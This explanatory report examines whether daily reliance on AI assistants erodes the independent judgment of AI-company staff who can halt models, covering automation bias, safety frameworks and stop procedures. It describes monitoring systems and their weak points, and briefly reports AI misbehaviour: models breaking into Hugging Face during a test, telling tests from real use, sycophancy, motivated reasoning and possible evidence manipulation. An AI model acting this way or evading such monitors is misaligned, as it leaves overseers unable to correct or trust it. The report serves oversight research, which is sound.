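# How daily reliance on AI assistants may erode the judgment of staff who can halt them

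## What is the worry, and what would it mean to lose independent judgment?

At companies that build large AI models, some engineers and executives can pause a training run, hold back a finished model, restrict how customers use it, or withdraw it after release. Many of them also use AI assistants all day for code, documents and data analysis, and the assistant is often the company's own model. The worry is that this reliance may erode the judgment they need to decide when to stop a model. Research on how relying on automation affects judgment began with aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and spread to hospitals. Research on language models (AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language) is much newer.

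In a hypothetical case, a safety lead has until evening to decide whether to halt a training run. The model has begun to score strangely on a test for deception, and the logs run to thousands of pages. The lead has a snapshot of that same model summarise the logs, check whether the strange scores could be chance, and draft a memo to the chief executive. The memo recommends letting the run continue. The lead reads it, finds it sensible and agrees. It would be hard for the lead to tell whether an equally fluent memo for halting would have seemed just as sensible.

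Some of this already happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk with that model, but added that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

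The worry is that people with the power to stop a model use it, or its close relatives, so heavily that they adopt the assistant's preferences, become surer than the evidence warrants, or lose the skill of checking the work themselves. Then, when someone ought to stop a model, nobody does, or somebody does it too late. None of these steps is certain. Heavy users might stay able to disagree, and a lead who defers to the assistant might have a colleague who doesn't. Reliance could also produce the opposite mistake, a needless halt on an overcautious assistant's advice. That would cost money, but a company can resume a paused run, while some harms from a dangerous model may be impossible to undo.

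### The terms

A stop decision is a decision to pause training, withhold a release, restrict use or roll back a model already in use. It is like a head teacher's decision to close the school before a forecast storm, which is certain to cause disruption and will draw complaints from parents if the storm turns away. Stop authority is a person's or body's recognised power within a company to make such a decision.

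Companies set out this power in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which model capabilities or risks require safeguards or a halt, and who decides. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger these measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and a passage that gives executive officers or their delegates the final say on deployment.

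Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. It produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav past a road-closed sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer misses a wrong word that the spellchecker did not underline. The safety lead would make a commission error by following a memo that the logs contradict, and an omission error by never opening the page of the logs that the summary left out.

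Both errors are possible only when there is a right answer. Often more than one option is defensible, and the assistant still favours one of them, which is called its lean. Deference means adopting that lean, whether because the person was persuaded, found it convenient or had no prior view. It can be harmless, as when someone lets a phone choose between two equally good restaurants.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or to endorse what they already think. For example, a chatbot might praise a business plan that the user is obviously proud of, when a frank friend would have asked about the rent. People seem to like agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 participants explained which AI adviser they preferred overall, and 31 of them said one reason was that it matched their own thinking, values or choices. An adviser can honestly agree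 with someone, so this result is only background to why sycophancy appeals.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. A driver who has used satnav for ten years may be unable to cross their own city without it. Similarly, the safety lead might lose the ability to do a statistical check they could once do by hand, and even to tell when it has gone wrong.

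### From cockpits to hospitals

Airlines and regulators put automation into the cockpit largely to reduce human error. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied whether it also caused new errors. Skitka's final report on the project, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when they needed to act. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges never did.

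In six of the 100 events, a response was needed but the aid gave no prompt. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while participants without it missed 0.18. In another six events, the gauges or map contradicted the aid's instructions, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Participants who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

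The aided group nevertheless did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. An aid can raise average performance and still make people much worse on the few occasions when it fails. A company that measures only the average would conclude that its staff judge better with the assistant. That might be true for most of their work, but the occasions when staff need to halt the assistant would be among the exceptions.

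In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. The second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error. The participants were students doing joystick and arithmetic tasks, which are very different from a release committee's work, but the result counts against assuming that adding a second person solves the problem.

The same pattern appeared in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to mistakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but errors rose by 86.6% when the software was wrong. When it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software, and most of the missed errors were serious.

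*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this work together with research on complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine too little, and explains both through attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it, which weakens the objection that professionals would know better than the students in the experiments. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model also showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

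The idea has since entered European law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply to the oversight of systems in use and do not cover a laboratory's decision to halt its own model.

### A test for independence

An independent judgment is one that would have been the same had the AI assistant leaned the other way on the same evidence. Write $E$ for the evidence, $L$ for the assistant's lean and $D(E, L)$ for the decision that the person reaches. The judgment is independent if

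$$D(E, \text{stop}) = D(E, \text{continue}).$$

Nobody can observe both sides of this equation for a single decision, because the lead gets only one memo. Over many decisions, an experimenter can randomly assign which way the assistant leans, as one trial with experts did, and compare how often people choose a given option under each lean. The difference between the two rates measures how much the assistant's lean changes people's choices.

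The test matters because assistants don't always simply report what the data show. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) had the model GLM-5.2 analyse disease risk, with discretion over how to run the analysis, and varied the framing so that a conclusion either fitted or opposed the model's prior expectations. The rate at which the model reached that conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the framings. The gap fell to 54 points when the prompt specified what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. So a user who already knows what the right analysis looks like can narrow the gap, although most of it remained in this case.

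A lead can use AI and still pass the test. Suppose the assistant finds a bug in the scoring code that explains the strange deception scores, and the lead opens the file and confirms it. The bug is now part of the evidence. If the assistant had argued for halting instead, the bug would still be there, and the lead would still have reason to continue. The lead agrees with the assistant for good reasons, and this kind of help is most of what people want an assistant for. Anthropic studied how conversations with AI can disempower users and likewise found the influence helpful in the vast majority of cases. It locates the danger in interactions that distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

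The phrase "on the same evidence" is difficult to apply when the assistant wrote the summary, because the assistant's lean may already have shaped what the lead saw. A lead who weighs the summary carefully could pass a test that holds the summary fixed but fail one that holds the raw logs fixed. For stop decisions, the second test is the one that matters, because evidence of danger would be in the logs.

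A decision that fails this test may still be correct, so the standard can seem too strict. It is sensible to give weight to a reliable adviser's opinion, or to leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds without first looking for the fire. But a person who decides this way is no longer a separate check on the model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's analysis misses one dangerous run in ten, and that a person reading the raw logs also misses one in ten, for unrelated reasons. Together they miss one in a hundred. If the person instead lets a run continue whenever the model's analysis favours continuing, together they miss one in ten, because the review catches nothing that the model missed.

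A person can pass the test and still judge badly. An executive who would continue the run whatever anyone said is independent of the assistant. Sycophancy also fits the test awkwardly, because the assistant is leaning toward the person's own view. A lead who privately hopes to continue receives a memo for continuing, takes it as a second opinion and stops looking. They might have made the same decision without the memo, but now they have a confidence in it that the logs don't support.

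### What sets stop decisions apart

Pilots and doctors get frequent practice at the judgments that these experiments tested, but staff who can halt a model rarely have to decide whether to do so. They may accept an assistant's help hundreds of times for each time they seriously consider halting a model, and nearly all of that help will have been good. If the run then continues without visible harm, nobody finds out whether stopping would have been right, so staff learn little from the experience. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is ending. The safety lead at four in the afternoon meets most of these conditions. The article also reports that automation bias seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is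 normal, which is the kind of advice an assistant gives when it recommends letting a run continue.

These decisions also involve heavy uncertainty, so the lean can influence them more. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which benchmark tasks could no longer clearly show that it was below Anthropic's next threshold for autonomous research, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with the tools then available or soon to come, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish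 tests from real use.

The company deciding whether to stop would bear the losses from stopping. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An executive with stop authority faces a similar dilemma, and stopping also means idle hardware, a late launch and a rival who did not pause. Those setbacks are visible within days, while the harm that a stop prevents never appears. Almost everyone involved therefore welcomes a competent argument for continuing, and an assistant with any tendency to sycophancy could easily guess which answer they prefer.

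Unusually, staff may have to judge the same AI that advises them. Skitka's students could always check the aid against gauges that were never wrong. A safety lead whose model has debugged its own evaluation software has no such check, or at least none that the model hasn't worked on. Anthropic's reassurance about Opus 4.6 rested partly on finding no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, and that finding presumably relied in part on the process the model had helped to repair.

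Such arrangements can arise without anyone choosing them. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents write programs that call on AI models, they overwhelmingly choose their own model as the judge. A risk report from Anthropic considers the possibility that models in heavy use at powerful organisations might "adversely influence decision-making", and rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. That threat model leaves out honest mistakes, but the worry about independent judgment has to include them, because a lead who defers to an honestly mistaken analysis fails to order a halt when one is needed, as does a lead deceived by a scheming model.

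### The missing study

No published study tests whether daily use of AI erodes the independent judgment of staff with the authority to halt AI systems. The nearest work concerns deliberate manipulation. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write that researchers have not yet systematically studied that threat and note that employees of leading laboratories are hard to recruit for experiments. They set automation bias aside as a separate question.

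The case therefore rests on indirect evidence, because the support for each step in the argument comes from different people doing different tasks. Even if every step is well supported where researchers tested it, the whole argument is less certain than any one step. Safety leads also differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make them more or less vulnerable. They know far more about how models fail than an undergraduate knows about a simulated autopilot, which ought to protect them. But Skitka's aid could only announce an event and recommend an action, while a language model can answer every objection the lead raises.

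## Who can halt a model at an AI company, and how is the decision made?

Large AI companies divide the job of the safety lead in the hypothetical case among several groups. Engineers on call can stop a training run within minutes. Safety leads and committees judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Executives, and sometimes boards, decide on releases and the largest training runs. An assistant's tilt toward one answer could affect any of these decisions, but it has the most scope to do so where the rules require broad judgment. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people near the top of the company make most of those judgments.

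### Stopping a run within minutes

In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced a rule for urgent cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass on anything that might be a problem.
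2. Automated investigators, which use more computing power, examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing.
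4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't do so conclusively, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

For models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers tests that involve tools and reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to its computing cost.

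Under the fourth step, unresolved doubt about an alarm leads to a pause. Normally, a run continues until someone makes the case for stopping it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in half an hour the teams can show that 70 of 100 alarms are false and 5 are real, but can't settle the other 25. They would pause 5 runs if the default were to continue, and 30 under OpenAI's rule.

A rule like OpenAI's protects independent judgment. The memo in the hypothetical case was fluent and sensible, but it did not prove that the strange scores were harmless. Under such a rule, the memo would not be enough to keep the run going, and the engineer could stop it without having to out-argue the assistant.

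But the protection only starts once there is an alarm. If the detectors or automated investigators miss something, the staff are never paged, and they make an omission error without having decided anything. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). A team with 30 minutes to read a very long record would also be tempted to have an AI read it. If the AI offers an innocent explanation in the twenty-fifth minute, the team has five minutes to decide whether that counts as conclusive.

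Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause, but OpenAI itself wrote only that it expects one, which is less strict. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who decides if the three teams disagree, or who may restart the run.

In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop a model, after an earlier alert had not led to the expected halt (Olivier, 2026, *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*). The new system, Control Room, halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the mechanism. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether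 the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service returns.

Some stops no longer need a person. The monitoring models can raise an alert or pause a task themselves, depending on the risk. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. These automatic halts don't depend on staff judgment, although staff presumably still decide when to resume. For every other stop, the 35 seconds begin only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act, which takes longer.

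### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

Someone usually has to work out from test results whether a model has a dangerous ability, because most such abilities don't set off an alarm. This usually takes days or weeks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt can end.

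Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests for which the company has set indicative scores in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, which makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group may conclude that the model is below the threshold or has crossed it, or it may ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. It also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical definition. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the document sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

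OpenAI has a cautious default for unclear cases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra after concluding from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported on 7 August 2026. By 1 September, the company had gathered more evidence and designated Astra its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

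This default resembles the 30-minute rule but is easier to defeat, because it is triggered by the experts' own uncertainty rather than by an alarm and a clock. If an assistant made them more certain than the evidence warranted, the precaution would not apply.

Anthropic relies even more on judgment. In October 2024 it stopped using predefined tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, and began to require an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far below it. Its reason was that predefined tests could miss new risks or be far too conservative. This seems right, since a test that is demanding one year can be trivial the next. But an assistant can help draft a written case, and the case can be persuasive without being correct.

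Even the thresholds that contain numbers need interpretation, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has crossed one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

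It also matters who assesses a model's risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who decides on releases and large training runs

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which probably steers it towards measures short of a halt. The board's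 Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. After deciding, they send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board.

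The board and the trust usually learn of a decision after it is made. They must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in it. Such an analysis is an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. In an early discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter doubted that the trust would provide "a meaningful check on Anthropic in practice". The trust's powers have grown since then, but outside reviewers still have 30 days to comment on a report that the executives have already approved. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

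Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached one of the company's capability thresholds could go on general release only after the appropriate corporate council judged its safety case adequate. The company could also put development or deployment on hold if its safeguards fell short. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team made release decisions, and the company committed to stop developing any model whose critical risks it could not mitigate. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to name individual "risk owners" and kept the option of temporarily shutting a system down.

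| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides, and who can step in | When the company halts or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central | Its safeguards fall short and either it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; board may reverse | A model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
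| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal experts, with outside help as needed | Corporate councils | A hold is one option if safeguards fall short |

The rules in the table can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, most with small edits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the revision only on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it had failed to rule out that level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes a rewrite of the whole document. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

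### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic's original promise, made in September 2023, was simpler than its current one. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The LessWrong discussion quotes an explanation that Anthropic could have to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures.

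Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

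The current policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two cases, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and it now says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

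GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the change is honest about the constraints on a single company. It also warns that Anthropic reports on its own performance, and that other companies might use the change to excuse weaker commitments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* says Anthropic "dialed back" its earlier language, and asks whether labs will put safety ahead of their financial ambitions. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, agrees that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough, but concludes that governments should stop companies from developing superhuman autonomous systems.

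Anthropic argues that a pause that merely hands the lead to a less careful company could leave everyone worse off. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race can make it, so an executive who would rather not stop can always use it.

The change also makes the decision harder to make independently. Under the old promise, the main question was whether the safeguards were good enough for the model. Decision-makers now also have to judge what competitors are about to build, how well those competitors will protect it, and whether the benefits of continuing justify the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply. That uncertainty gives any bias in an assistant's answers more room to influence the decision. Requiring approval from the board and the trust involves more people, but this helps less if they all read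 the same AI-assisted analysis.

OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it adjust its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### What the law adds

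Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mentions automation bias, hardly applies to the staff who can halt a model at an AI company. It would cover them if they oversaw a high-risk system, such as one that employers use to screen job applicants. Summarising test logs for a safety lead is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

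Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. They can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which requires a written safety framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on the code and on California's SB 53 to write a template framework. In the template, a company compares its measured risks with preset tiers and checks whether its safeguards work before it proceeds with development, release or use. Companies set much of the detail of these tiers themselves. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so some of the authority to halt a model lies outside the companies.

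SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. According to TensorFeed's summary, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. The law makes it riskier for a company to publish a stop rule and then ignore it, but does not specify when a company must stop.

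OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet both sets of rules. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it accepts a risk, it documents its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. These records could help staff reconsider a decision later, but only if someone rereads them. If staff write down in January what would change their minds, they have a standard in June that no assistant's summary has influenced in the meantime.

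SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns, and companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient, and gives at least 200 employees the complete Risk Report. An engineer who thinks the executives have accepted a bad analysis can therefore report it. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and colleagues who rely on the same assistant may all miss it.

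### Rules on the deciders' own use of AI

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the possibility that people with the authority to halt a model will defer to an AI assistant. Neither requires them to form a view before reading an AI-written summary, disclose how they used AI to reach a decision, or have someone check the original evidence without AI.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing reliance on AI in its recommendations for the industry. It warns that once models can automate AI research, they might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might also be good at deception. It says developers should then meet very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. But Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation alone, and the recommendation concerns deliberate tampering by a model,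 not honest mistakes.

The same part of the policy recommends controls to stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on using its models. These controls would guard against an executive who misuses a model, but not one who trusts it too much. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs for security threats and other problems. This may well catch problems that people would miss, but it also means that AI examines the evidence before people do.

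OpenAI's documents have a similar gap. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, with influence operations and election interference as the main examples, but does not discuss a model's effect on the company's own decisions. The Preparedness Framework includes one relevant idea in its list of possible ways to show that oversight of a misaligned model works. A company could study whether people with the right expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags" before significant harm occurs. Such a study would measure how staff behave when an AI system warns them of danger, but not how they behave when the system reassures them and they ought to stop anyway.

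## How much do these people, and the evidence they see, depend on the models?

Most published statistics on AI use inside the companies cover engineers and researchers. They matter for stop decisions because on-call engineers can halt a run and researchers produce the evidence that executives read before a release.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, a tool in which its Claude models edit files and run commands. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%. Some 55% used it daily to find and fix errors in code, and 42% used it daily to understand existing code.

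The transcripts came from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, and the average number of human turns in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, where 5 means weeks or months of expert work.

Even so, more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They said they checked Claude's work, especially when the stakes were high, and they tended to keep strategy and design for themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, because a stop decision is the kind of high-stakes judgment they said they keep. But many said the boundary keeps shifting, and the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code grew from 1.0% to 9.9% in six months. One engineer compared Claude Code to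 Google Maps, which they had first used only on unfamiliar routes. They now follow it on their daily commute and "just trust that it considered all options".

The teams closest to a decision to halt a model also use Claude. The Alignment & Safety team often used Claude Code to visualise its data. Nearly half of the Security team's use was for understanding code, particularly its security implications. A chart can hide a brief spike in deceptive behaviour if the code behind it averages over too long a period, and a researcher who didn't write that code may not know how long the period is.

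People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part in the survey, since about half of the respondents answered posts on internal message channels and the rest were the 31% who replied when Anthropic contacted 207 people directly. Respondents also gave their names when answering questions about their employer's product. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands 20 points wide, so the 59% is an average of rough guesses. The lowest band for delegation, 0–20%, includes anyone who could delegate nothing. The transcripts avoid these problems, but they can't show whether people stepped in less because they trusted Claude more or because it made fewer mistakes.

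### Use in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time (Fortune, 2026), which gave it a reason to stress how much its product can do.

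With so much new code, human review became a bottleneck. Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past work and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the automated review is an improvement. But Claude is now checking code that Claude wrote, and each engineer has far more code to understand than before.

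Some staff find this disorienting. One told colleagues that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Anthropic selected these remarks from internal discussions, so they don't show how common such feelings are. But a training run that starts behaving strangely could easily cause such a day, and the engineer on call might have to decide quickly whether to halt it.

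Favaro and Clark say that people still have the advantage in judgment, including in choosing "which results to trust". They also report a test of how long this may last. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work so far and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from the company's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so good human judgment still mattered a lot. But a researcher can't know in the moment whether they have chosen well or taken a detour. Even this measure of human judgment also used Claude as the judge.

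Google's figures also show heavy use, with people still involved. AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), though that figure doesn't measure how closely people examined the code. In a November interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but the remark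 suggests that the reliance is growing.

Staff sometimes rely on a different model from the one they are judging. Some Google DeepMind teams, for example, use Claude Code. Some staff are also expected to use AI. TechSpot describes internal documents in which Meta set a target for AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. Such a target makes it harder for engineers to stay in practice by working without AI.

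### Approving actions out of habit

Coding agents can ask permission before they run a command. This is a small, everyday version of a stop decision, because a person sees the command and can refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are presumably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

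An automated checker, which is also an AI system, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they should have caught about 16. So the commands the checker missed were, if anything, harder than average for people too. Adding human review would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

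The experiment is limited evidence about stop decisions. Anthropic published it to explain why it was making the checker the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. People also pay more attention to bigger questions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A release committee's work is more like reviewing a plan, so the finding about fatigue applies less to the committee than to an engineer who supervises evaluation runs all day.

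At Anthropic, the automated checker is now the default for all internal use of Claude Code. In one session, it flagged commands from Claude that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Customers also give Claude more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with use, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that the default settings required approval of every action at the time, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Anthropic says Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them plenty of time to form habits.

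### Fewer second opinions

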